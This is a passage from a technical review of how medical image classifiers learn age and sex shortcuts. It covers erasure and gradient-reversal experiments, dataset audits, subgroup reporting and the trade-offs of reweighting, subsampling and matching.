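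Parikh and colleagues tested both ways of removing sex information on CheXpert after discarding half of the women with fluid in the lung tissue, which made disease rates more unequal between men and women. With ordinary training, a probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.98, and the gap in error rates between the sexes was 0.10. Removing sex information across all patients reduced the gap to 0.05, and removing it within each diagnosis reduced it to 0.02. Both methods lowered the AUROC for disease only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.83.

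Global removal looks better in these results than the theory suggests. The team attributes this to incomplete removal, since probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.6. In a non-medical dataset where global removal lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.52, the gap in error rates grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Partial removal can therefore help even when complete removal would be harmful.

### Readable but hardly used

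Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a head can ignore readable information. They erased 24 patient characteristics, one at a time, from the frozen chest X-ray embeddings of six encoders. After each erasure, they refitted a logistic regression for each of ten findings and measured how far its AUROC fell.

| Characteristic | Probe's AUROC before erasure | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
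|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Erasing age lowered the AUROC by 0.012. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding explained 50.6% of the variation in how much erasing it lowered the AUROC. Among the yes-or-no characteristics, how well a probe could read them explained only another 0.6 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the head gives weight only to whatever predicts the labels.

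The figure for age probably overstates how much the model uses age itself, because global erasure also removes signs of disease that are more common in older patients. Kim and colleagues therefore call their measure an association, not proof that the model relies on age. The figure for sex doesn't have this problem, because there was almost no fall. But it applies only to linear heads, and a non-linear head might use information that the erasure didn't remove.

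### Erasure and missed disease in younger patients

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026) used *LEACE* to erase age, sex and race together from frozen embeddings of CheXpert images. The team trained small neural networks as heads on both the original and the erased embeddings, then measured underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients whom the classifier labelled "No Finding". The table shows how many percentage points higher this share was than in the largest age group.

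| Encoder | Patients' age | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| RAD-DINO | Under 40 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| RAD-DINO | 40 to 60 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. With BiomedCLIP, the gap for patients aged 80 and over changed from −2.7 to +3.5 points, meaning that their disease had been missed less often than the largest group's and was now missed more often. This is consistent with the classifier having used old age as evidence of disease, which makes it miss fewer sick old people and more sick young ones.

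The improvement may have been smaller with RAD-DINO because more age information remained in its embedding after erasure. A non-linear probe predicted age from that embedding with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.561 for BiomedCLIP. The heads were also non-linear, so they could have used the remaining information.

This is direct evidence that the erased information contributed to the unequal errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of age. The team erased three attributes at once, and global erasure can also alter signs of disease. The results come from only three random starts. A useful check would be to remove the same number of random directions, as Kim and colleagues did in a separate test of non-linear erasure.

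Kim and colleagues erased age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together, which lowered the average AUROC by 0.026 but left the gaps between age groups and between the sexes unchanged, with only 58 of 120 comparisons improving. This appears to contradict the November study, but Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, while the November study measured gaps in missed disease at a fixed threshold.

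The thousand-patient example shows how both results can be true. The best classifier and one that uses only the sign both have an AUROC of 0.75 in each age group, so neither has an AUROC gap. At the 50% threshold, however, the best classifier misses only younger cases, while the sign-only classifier's missed cases are spread equally across the age groups. Relying on age shifts a whole age group's scores up or down. This changes who crosses the threshold but not how patients rank within the group, so an AUROC gap can't detect this kind of shortcut. The two studies also used different hospitals, heads and erased attributes, so the choice of measure may not fully explain why their results differ.

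### Turning the encoding of age up and down

Brown and colleagues changed the training signal instead. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, called effusion, in the NIH chest X-ray collection, and attached a second head to the encoder to predict the patient's age. In each training step, the encoder received the gradient from the diagnosis plus the gradient from the age head multiplied by a chosen factor:

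encoder's gradient = gradient of the diagnosis loss + factor × gradient of the age loss

With a positive factor, the encoder learns features that help to predict age. With a factor of zero, the age head has no influence on the encoder, which trains as usual. A negative factor reverses the gradient, so the encoder learns features that make age harder to predict, while the age head is still trained to predict it. The team trained 125 networks, using five random starts for each of 25 factors.

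They then fitted a linear probe to each frozen encoder to predict age. A larger average error means the encoder kept less information about age. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The ordinary effusion network's error was 11.9 years, closer to that of guessing. The 125 networks covered the range between these two errors, 6.4 to 13.6 years.

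The last step correlated this age error with each network's separation, which measures how strongly its error rates change with age. A negative correlation means that networks retaining less information about age also have lower separation, and Brown and colleagues take this as the sign of a shortcut. If the age information in the encoder is incidental, varying it should not systematically change the errors.

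They repeated the experiment on two altered versions of the training data. For the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they dropped patients so that the ages of the two groups approximately matched. They left the remaining images unchanged.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | AUROC for effusion | Correlation between age error and separation |
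|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

The correlation grew as the data became more skewed and was no longer significant when the skew was removed, as expected of a test for shortcuts. Balancing the data also reduced unfairness without lowering AUROC. Networks trained on skewed data had a higher AUROC only because the test patients had the same skew, and their performance fell when Brown and colleagues tested them on the original or balanced data.

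In the biased data, reversing the age gradient roughly halved the separation and slightly lowered AUROC. Some separation remained, so this correction was less complete than balancing.

A negative factor may simply damage the network. A network that guesses has no age trend in its errors, so general damage could produce a negative correlation without any shortcut. Brown and colleagues excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.8, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Their results for other findings are more reassuring, because damage would be expected to flatten the age trend for them too. In the original data, they found no such correlation for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. For "Abnormal" (any finding at all), the correlation was reversed, so networks that kept more age information were fairer.

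The reversed result also shows that relying less on age isn't always better. The team suggests that those networks used age too little. This is plausible, because if a sign of disease looks different in old and young lungs, a network needs some information about age to interpret it.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge limits to the test. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its strength, and it works only if the factors produce a wide range of age encoding. It is also unreliable when some groups are too small to estimate their error rates precisely. A hospital can't apply it to a purchased model, because it requires training a family of networks.

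### The same encoding with different consequences

The most direct evidence that a network can encode age without using it comes from comparing networks that encoded age equally well but were trained on different data. Brown and colleagues selected networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so a probe for age would have given them all about the same score. The 24 networks trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, which corresponds to a 1.6% change in the odds per decade of age. The 43 trained on biased data had an average separation of 0.0384, which corresponds to a 47% change.

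The networks trained on balanced data presumably kept so much information about age only because training the age head required it. That information wouldn't have helped their diagnosis heads during training, since age didn't predict effusion in the balanced data.

This seems to contradict the strong correlation that Yang, Zhang and colleagues found between how well a probe reads age from a network and how unequal the network's errors are. But all their networks were trained on the same dataset, so the link between age and diagnosis was the same for each. The effect of age on the output also depends on the weight that the head gives it, and this link largely determines that weight. Differences in encoding can therefore explain differences in unfairness when the link is fixed, but the same encoding can be harmless or harmful when the link varies between datasets.

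In the thousand-patient example, suppose first that the embedding represents age perfectly. Age's weight of 1.39 then exceeds the sign's 1.10, and the classifier misses every case among younger patients and none among older ones. Now suppose the embedding gives the wrong age group for a random fifth of the patients. The encoded age group then matches the diagnosis in only 68% of patients, so its weight falls to ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75. The classifier now follows the sign in every diagnosis and misses 25% of the cases in both age groups. Encoding age less accurately has removed the gap between the groups, as it might among networks trained on one skewed dataset.

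If age is unrelated to the diagnosis in the training data, the classifier gives it zero weight, even if the embedding represents age well. In that case, a probe's score doesn't measure the classifier's fairness.

Probe scores are therefore most useful for comparing networks trained on the same skewed data, and they can mislead when the training data differ. Even on a single dataset, the relationship doesn't always hold, as the results for atelectasis and "Abnormal" show.

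### Unequal errors without a detectable shortcut

Brown and colleagues studied a network that distinguishes skin conditions in photographs. It encoded age strongly, learned from data in which age predicted the diagnosis, and made errors that varied with age, but they detected no link between the encoding and the errors. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, a much larger difference than in the biased effusion data. The network's embedding predicted age with an error of 9.6 years, compared with 7.3 for a network trained to predict age and 13.3 for guessing the average age.

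For acne, the ordinary network had a separation between 0.058 and 0.076, so the odds changed roughly twofold per decade of age. It missed acne considerably more often in older patients. Changing how age was encoded had no systematic effect on this. The correlation between age error and separation was −0.177 (p = 0.075).

Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older skin, older patients with acne may be too rare in the training data, or their labels may be less accurate. If so, hiding age from the encoder would not help, but collecting more photographs of older patients with acne might.

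The evidence against a shortcut is weaker than the contrast with effusion suggests. The correlation for acne is only slightly closer to zero than the −0.224 taken as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, although the two fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% significance threshold. Brown and colleagues also report that age encoding in the skin network stayed close to its ordinary level over a wide range of factors, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The experiment shows that large age differences in errors need not come mainly from a shortcut, but it can't rule out that a shortcut contributed to the differences seen here.

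## Audits of clinical datasets: baselines, subgroup results and matched patients

Brown and colleagues had to train 125 networks to test for a single shortcut. A hospital that has only its patient records and a classifier's predictions can run several checks that require less computation, and the one that requires the least uses only the records.

### Tabulating the diagnosis by age and sex

The team starts by counting the sick and healthy patients in each age-sex cell. It should do this for each contributing hospital as well as for the whole dataset, because merging a children's collection with an adult one can create a link between age and disease that exists in neither.

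Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York health system, about 3% of which had a reported fracture. The average age in their test set was 61, and the figures for their subsamples imply that the patients with fractures were in their mid-seventies. Such a gap is expected for hip fractures, so these figures alone can't show whether it is a problem.

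It helps to compare the table with one for the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected voice and cough recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Many of the volunteers had sought a test because they felt ill, so the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66. In a random sample of a population with 2% infected, it would be 0.15. A model that only detected a sore throat would therefore look much better in the study than in general use.

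### A baseline without the image

Next, the team fits a small model, such as a logistic regression, to age and sex alone and tests it on the same patients as the image model. They should group age into bands or fit a curve to it, because risk doesn't always rise steadily with age.

For the thousand patients, age alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the lesion sign alone and 0.88 for the best classifier. An image model that only matches the age baseline may be detecting only age. A model that scores below the baseline can still be useful. The classifier that uses only the lesion sign scores lower, but it works equally well in both age groups.

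Adding the image model's output to the baseline is more informative. In the example, this would raise the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 if the output reflected the lesion sign, but would not raise it if the output reflected only age.

Badgeley and colleagues don't give a baseline for age and sex alone, but a model that used sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.78 for their image model. Hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, gave 0.89 without any image. Adding the image to the patient variables raised the AUROC to 0.86, so the image contained further information. But the image brought no improvement when added to the hospital variables, which suggests that much of this information concerned the scanner or the workflow rather than the bone. Beating a baseline of age and sex therefore doesn't show that a model detects the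 disease, because the gain can come from another confounder.

### G-AUDIT

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure how well an attribute such as age predicts the diagnosis and how well a network can predict that attribute from the input. Their procedure, G-AUDIT, ranks attributes by risk before anyone trains a diagnostic model.

An attribute's utility is its mutual information with the diagnosis, the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

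utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For the thousand patients, age has a utility of 0.193 and lowers the average cross-entropy loss by the same amount. Drenkow and colleagues also correct for chance, because an attribute with many categories will appear to predict any label slightly.

Detectability is the mutual information between a patient's true attribute, such as age or sex, and the attribute a network predicts from the input. The dataset is split into parts, and the predictions for each part come from a network trained on the others, so no network is tested on patients it was trained on.

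An attribute predictor, like a probe, can infer a patient's age from signs of disease. When the disease shapes the input, as in an X-ray, the team therefore trains a separate predictor for each diagnosis. It doesn't do this when the input determines the label, because splitting patients by outcome can then make unrelated traits appear linked. Among patients who died in intensive care, for example, those without trauma wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

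Both scores have to be high for an attribute to be a likely shortcut. Using an attribute that doesn't predict the label won't reduce the loss, however clearly it shows, and an attribute that the input conceals is out of the network's reach. The results for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign, include examples of both:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
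|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Sex was almost useless for predicting malignancy in these data. Age had about two thirds of the year's utility but only an eighth of its detectability. The year and the image size are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), a news report on the method's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes two clinics with different cameras, one of which treated mostly high-risk patients. One clinic also often placed a ruler beside the lesion.

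The low detectability of age is limited evidence against an age shortcut, because Drenkow and colleagues divided age into 18 five-year bands, which are hard to predict. A classifier only has to separate older patients from younger ones to use age as a shortcut. Jones and Glocker's classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.80 on HAM10000, one of the sources of ISIC 2019.

To estimate how much harm a given utility could cause, the team added an artificial mark to the images, varied its link with the diagnosis, and tested the trained networks on images where the link was reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, AUROC fell by up to about 0.2. This is a worst case for a perfectly readable mark and probably overstates the danger from age.

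The other two audits provide little information about age. The health-record audit examined sex, race and clinical specialty in 5,201 short passages from clinical notes, labelled for stigmatizing language. Specialty had a higher utility than sex in two of the three tasks. In the third, which concerned doctors' doubts about a patient's credibility, sex had the highest detectability of any attribute in any task, but its utility was low. A model that relied on specialty could still have different error rates for male and female patients, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female.

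The third dataset held 34,386 intensive-care records for predicting death. The audit covered ethnicity, insurance, treatments and missing measurements, but not age or sex. Age was one of the model's inputs, so its detectability would have been trivially high. Its utility would probably have been high too, because older patients in intensive care die more often. Drenkow and colleagues accept that an attribute with a causal role in the outcome is useful even if it scores high on both measures, and they leave that judgement to clinicians.

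### Errors within each cell

Once the classifier is trained, the team can calculate the rates of missed cases and false alarms for each age group and sex, at the threshold the clinic will use.

The pattern of errors gives a clue to their cause. If a classifier raises its scores with age, missed cases will be concentrated among younger patients and false alarms among older ones, as with the best classifier for the thousand patients. If the disease is simply harder to recognise in one group, that group will tend to have more missed cases but no fewer false alarms. However, when age is a real risk factor, a classifier that uses it properly also produces the first pattern, so that pattern doesn't show whether using age is justified.

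A good overall result can conceal very poor results in one group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate the lowest sensitivity (true-positive rate) that a group could have, given the overall figure:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share

A chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where women made up 47% of patients. If all the missed cases were women, its sensitivity among women would be 66%.

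Walston and colleagues calculate a group's lowest possible sensitivity from its share of all patients, but sensitivity depends only on the sick ones. The difference matters only when age is linked to the diagnosis. In the thousand-patient example, the best classifier has an overall sensitivity of 80%. Younger people make up half of all patients, which would put their lowest possible sensitivity at 60%. But they make up only 20% of the sick, so their sensitivity can fall to zero, as it does with this classifier.

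Each age and sex group also needs enough patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires about 139 patients with the disease in each group, and the difference between two such groups would still be uncertain by about 7 points. If one patient in ten has the disease, the dataset needs about 1,400 patients of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues examined were probably too small to compare men with women, let alone several age groups within each sex.

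### Retesting on matched patients

For a matched retest, the team pairs sick patients with healthy ones of the same age and sex and discards anyone left unpaired. Developers can build training data in the same way, but here only the test set changes. The thousand patients would yield 200 pairs, with 100 patients in each cell. The AUROC of a classifier that uses only age would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, and that of the best classifier from 0.88 to 0.63. Any test set with equal cells would give the same values.

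Badgeley and colleagues built several matched test sets, each with all 207 X-rays labelled as fractures and about as many without:

| Variables matched | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (full test set of 5,970 X-rays) | 0.78 |
| None (random subsample) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

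The random subsample shows that shrinking the test set did not lower the score. Matching on age and sex made almost no difference, despite the large age gap between patients with and without fractures. The score fell only when the team also matched on symptoms, and it fell again, to a level indistinguishable from guessing, when they added hospital variables. Symptoms may not fully explain the first drop, to 0.67, because matching on them also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two main scanners.

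The study is good evidence that a model can score 0.78 without detecting fractures, but its model was unusually prone to this. Its encoder was trained on everyday photographs and never on X-rays. The head received only the ten leading principal components of the embedding, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Badgeley and colleagues also retested a stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which first zoomed in on the joint and kept the image at high resolution. That model scored 0.99 on both a random subsample and a fully matched one, although fewer variables were available for matching.

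The COVID-19 recordings gave a similarly large drop. Coppock and colleagues' best classifier had an AUROC of 0.846 on a random split of the data, but 0.619 on 907 infected and 907 uninfected people matched on sex, ten-year age band, recruitment programme, cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptoms. The two scores come from classifiers trained on different parts of the data, so matching may not account for the whole difference.

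No test matched people on age and sex alone, so the result can't show how much those two contributed. Symptoms are the likelier cause, because they were strongly linked to infection among the volunteers. Even the remaining 0.619 may not reflect the sound of the disease. When the team replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person, a simpler classifier still scored 0.55, down from 0.60. They took this as a hint of an unmeasured confounder, such as the recording environment.

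A model for Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in young children, seems to show the opposite. In *Identifying the risk of Kawasaki disease*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the model on routine blood tests from feverish children under seven. They then resampled the children without the disease to match the ages and sexes of those with it, and retrained it. The AUROC went from 0.957 to 0.955, and they concluded that the model is not biased by age or sex.

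But there was little confounding to remove. The children with Kawasaki disease were on average 20.9 months old and 60% were boys, while the others were on average 24.2 months old and 56% were boys. If ages were normally distributed, age alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.55. The test set also stayed unmatched, so this was not a matched retest like the other two. The result shows that balancing barely reduced performance here, but a model could behave quite differently if it were trained on groups with and without the disease that were decades apart in age.

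### When a matched score is too low

A matched test removes the contribution of age whether or not that contribution is legitimate. If a clinic's future patients have the same mix of ages and diagnoses as the thousand patients, the best classifier will achieve an AUROC of 0.88 there, and the matched score of 0.63 is a poor forecast. The matched score measures only how well the model separates sick from healthy patients when age can't help.

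Even for that question, an AUROC of 0.63 is too low, because the classifier adds points for age and so ranks many healthy older patients above sick younger ones. Its AUROC within each age group is 0.75. Reporting both figures shows how well the model detects disease among patients of similar age and how much its use of age lowers the AUROC when ages are pooled. Coppock and colleagues also calculated the AUROC within their matched groups and found it close to 0.62 throughout, so pooling does not explain their low score.

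Matching can also make the task harder. A 75-year-old who has just fallen but has no fracture is harder to distinguish from a fracture patient than a healthy 40-year-old is, because the older hip may be worn or thin. AUROC would then fall somewhat even for a model that uses no shortcut. And matching on a symptom that the disease causes, such as a cough, removes part of the evidence for the disease.

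Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately, since a questionnaire is an easier way to detect a cough than a neural network. They also simulated a general population in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, with the same ages in both groups and equal numbers of men and women. The audio classifier's AUROC in this population was 0.733, well above the 0.619 it scored in the matched test. But a model that used questionnaire data on symptoms and demographics scored 0.757, and by simple arithmetic a single yes-or-no question about symptoms would have scored 0.725. Combining audio with the questionnaire raised the AUROC to 0.787. The matched test understated how well the classifier would perform in the general population, but not how much it would add to a questionnaire.

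Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system can benefit from using age and other known facts. To estimate how much performance drops when a doctor counts those facts twice, they used a formula that treats the image score and the patient variables as independent. It reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The drop is small on average, but AUROC wouldn't reveal a systematic overestimate of risk in older patients.

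### How often device makers report results by age and sex

Hospitals that buy a classifier can rarely look up its subgroup results. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 published validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients and the results for at least one age, sex or ethnic group. Of the 366 studies that stated how many patients were men and women, 59 (16%) gave results for each sex. Of all 545 studies, 67 (12%) gave results by age, but 27 of those left out the number of patients in each age group. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

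These figures describe journal articles, not the documents that manufacturers submit for clearance. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, describes a review by Siontis and colleagues of devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Information on sex subgroups was available for 28.7% of the clinical performance studies and on age subgroups for 23.2%. Many devices had no such study, so the share of all devices with this information is lower.

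Reviews disagree about how often manufacturers disclose the make-up of the test group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no demographic data for 95.5% of devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found data on sex for 43.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The reviews evidently differ in the devices they cover or in what they count as reporting. A reader who knows that half the test patients were women still can't tell how many of the women's cases the device missed. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no published results by age, sex or ethnicity for any product approved in Japan.

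## How reweighting, stratified sampling and matching work, and when they fail

Developers can rebalance a dataset without collecting new images. They can count some patients more than others (reweighting), draw patients in fixed proportions (stratified sampling), or discard patients until the ages match (matching). All three methods aim at joint balancing, which makes age and diagnosis statistically independent in the training data.

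### The joint balancing weight

Schrouff and colleagues define joint balancing by the weight that each case receives:

weight = P(diagnosis) × P(attribute) ÷ P(diagnosis, attribute)

Each cell's weight is the share of patients who would fall into it if diagnosis and attribute were independent, divided by the share who actually do. Half of the thousand patients are sick and half are older, so each cell would hold 25% of them under independence. Older sick patients and younger healthy patients each make up 40%, so they get a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625. Older healthy patients and younger sick patients each make up 10%, so they get a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 2.5. After weighting, each cell counts as 250 patients.

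The lesion sign remains as informative as before, because everyone in a cell has the same weight. Among older patients with the sign, the 300 sick ones count as 187.5 and the 25 healthy ones as 62.5, so the odds of disease are 3 to 1. Among younger patients with the sign, the 75 sick ones count as 187.5 and the 100 healthy ones as 62.5, which gives the same odds. Age therefore adds no information, and the best classifier uses only the sign.

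That classifier finds 75% of the cases in both age groups. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 75% in the original cohort, but rises from 50% to 75% in a cohort where age and disease are unrelated.

Rao and colleagues derive a more general weight, which is a cell's share of the population of interest divided by its share of the sample. Joint balancing is the special case in which the population has the same proportions of sick and of older patients as the sample, but no link between age and sickness. A hospital that knows its own patient mix can weight the sample to match that mix instead. If half of its patients are older, and 60% of the older and 30% of the younger patients are sick, the weights would be 0.75 for the older sick, 2 for the older healthy, 1.5 for the younger sick and 0.875 for the younger healthy.

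The derivation assumes that the sampled patients in each cell are representative of that cell in the population. If doctors X-rayed young people only when they were very ill, the 100 younger sick patients would all be severe cases. Counting each of them 2.5 times would still give the network no examples of mild disease in young patients.

### Balancing only the diagnosis or only age

Balancing age or disease alone leaves the link between them intact. Half of the thousand patients are already sick and half are older, so balancing either variable alone would leave every weight at 1.

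The same holds when the proportions are unequal. The odds of disease are 4 to 1 among the older patients and 1 to 4 among the younger ones, so the odds ratio is 16. Counting every sick patient twice doubles both odds, so the ratio stays at 16. Counting every older patient twice leaves both odds unchanged. Only a weight that depends on the combination of age and diagnosis can bring the ratio down to 1.

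Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, extend this to three variables. In one of their four datasets, taken from CheXpert, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was a pacemaker. Pacemaker and diagnosis matched in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. They measured the distance from an evenly balanced dataset by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

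| Variables balanced | Distance from an even dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 0.527 |
| Diagnosis alone, pacemaker alone or sex alone | 0.527 |
| Diagnosis and sex together | 0.527 |
| Diagnosis and pacemaker together | 0.113 |
| All three together | 0 |

The remaining 0.113 reflects a link that the four-cell weights don't touch. Among patients with the same pacemaker status, sex still predicts the diagnosis.

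Balancing on the wrong variable can also lower performance. A developer might balance the sexes because the uncorrected networks did worse on one of them, but across all four datasets and four correction methods, grouping by the equivalent of sex lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Splitting the right cells more finely did no harm, and balancing still helped when the team put up to 10% of cases in the wrong cell. Both results are reassuring for anyone who has to divide age into bands.

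Balancing age alone is meant to correct representation skew, but it may not help even with that. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chest X-ray network on sets of equal size with 0 to 100% older patients. Accuracy on older patients was the same whatever their proportion. In skin images, accuracy on one source collection was almost 10% lower if fine-tuning had included no images from it. They link the difference between the two results to how far apart the groups lie in the embedding before fine-tuning. That is plausible, but each network had already trained on a random mix of patients, which may be why the mix used in fine-tuning mattered so little for age.

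### Weights, copies and discarded patients

Developers can balance the cells in several ways, which use the thousand patients differently:

| Method | What the developer does | Training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Multiplies each case's loss by its weight | 1,000, worth about 640 equally weighted ones |
| Subsampling | Discards patients at random until every cell is as small as the smallest | 400 |
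| Oversampling | Repeats patients in the rare cells until every cell is as large as the largest | 1,600, of which 600 are copies |
| Cell-balanced mini-batches | Draws each small training batch equally from all cells | 1,000 draws per pass, with repeats |
| Matching | Pairs sick and healthy patients of the same age and sex and discards the rest | 400 |

The 640 is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise average. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5. If half the patients are sick, half are older, and q is the share whose age agrees with their diagnosis, the effective sample size is 4q(1 − q) times the number of patients. At q = 0.99, age and diagnosis would disagree in only ten of the thousand patients, and no scheme can make up for having so few. The effective sample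 size would be only about 40, and subsampling would keep 20 patients.

Oversampling has the same effective size as reweighting, because a copy contains no new information, but it takes more computation. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) balanced brain scans by both sex and source study, each of which had matched the target in 90% of cases, and this enlarged the training set by 224%. The evaluation can also become unreliable if developers copy cases before setting aside the test patients. If a random fifth of the 1,600 cases became the test set, a test copy of a rare patient would have a 99% chance of having a duplicate in the training set.

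Stratified sampling for neural networks usually means cell-balanced mini-batches. With four cells, a batch of 32 holds eight patients from each. Over many batches this amounts to reweighting, but in a short training run it is closer to subsampling, as Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One pass of 1,000 draws with replacement takes 250 from each cell. On average, these include 92 of the 100 patients in a rare cell but only 186 of the 400 in a common one.

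Idrissi and colleagues report that their best network for the hair-colour task had seen only 44% of the majority images when it stopped after three passes. Their formula gives about 44% after one pass and roughly 83% after three, so the resemblance to subsampling weakens faster than they suggest.

Matching and subsampling give the same result for the thousand patients, but they can differ in other cohorts. Subsampling cuts every cell to the size of the smallest, while matching only equalizes the numbers of sick and healthy patients at each age. Suppose a cohort has 300 older sick, 100 older healthy, 50 younger sick and 400 younger healthy patients. Subsampling keeps 50 from each cell, or 200 patients in all. Matching keeps 100 older pairs and 50 younger pairs, or 300 patients.

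Matching does not discard patients at random. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting muscle strength from brain scans, with sex as the confounder. Pairing men and women of equal strength removes the link between sex and strength, but it discards much of the data on the strongest and weakest people, so the model trains on a narrower range of strength than it will be used on. Matching patients who have a disease of old age with healthy people of the same age would likewise discard mostly the oldest patients, because healthy people their age are scarce. Rao and colleagues add that matches become much harder to find as the number of confounders grows.

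Researchers can avoid the waste by matching patients during recruitment. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* counts this among the best strategies but notes that it makes large samples harder to collect.

Any method that gives rare cells more influence also gives more influence to the errors in them. If doctors had missed the disease in 5% of the 400 older sick patients, those 20 people would be labelled healthy and grouped with the 100 older patients who really are. One in six patients in that cell would then have the wrong label, and each would have a weight of more than two.

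### Why a stratified split hides the skew

Developers commonly use a stratified split, which gives the training and test sets the same proportions of each diagnosis, age group and sex. Unlike stratified sampling for balance, it preserves the original proportions. A fifth of the thousand patients would give a test set with cells of 80, 20, 20 and 80. A classifier that looks only at age is right for 80% of patients in both sets, so comparing its training and test accuracy doesn't reveal that it relies on age.

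*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) shows how much such a split can conceal. Its classifiers were trained to detect Parkinson's disease from phone sensor recordings of people walking, and they reached AUROCs above 0.81. The training and test sets had similar mixes of age, sex and disease, but the healthy participants were usually younger than the patients and less often women.

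The team then shuffled the diagnoses among people of the same sex and age group and trained the classifiers again. Shuffling removes any link between gait and disease except the one through age and sex. The classifiers still reached an AUROC of around 0.7. The team estimated from the two results that the AUROC would have been about 0.66 without the confounding.

This check needs no new patients, but it requires retraining many times. A simpler safeguard is to leave the training set alone and choose a test set in which age and diagnosis are unrelated. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* uses the term "confound-isolating cross-validation" for a repeated version of this method. It warns that the sampling must not select the same test patients every time, because the repetitions would then add no evidence.

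### Continuous age

Age has to be divided into bands before patients can be counted in cells, and a wide band leaves confounding inside it. Suppose 300 of the 400 older sick patients are over 75, but only 25 of the 100 older healthy ones are. With weights for just two age groups, the over-75s count as 187.5 sick and 62.5 healthy patients, so their odds of being sick are 3 to 1. The odds for the rest of the older group are 1 to 3, so age still predicts disease within the older group as well as the lesion sign does.

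Adding a third band for the over-75s removes this difference, but it raises the weight of the 25 healthy patients over 75 from 2.5 to 6.5 and lowers the effective sample size from 640 to about 475. Subsampling all six cells to the size of the smallest would keep only 150 patients, while matching within the three bands would still keep 400.

*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a common misperception the belief that dividing a continuous variable into categories fully controls for it. According to *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool*, very broad age categories can leave a serious risk of bias when a study of heart risks compares groups of different ages.

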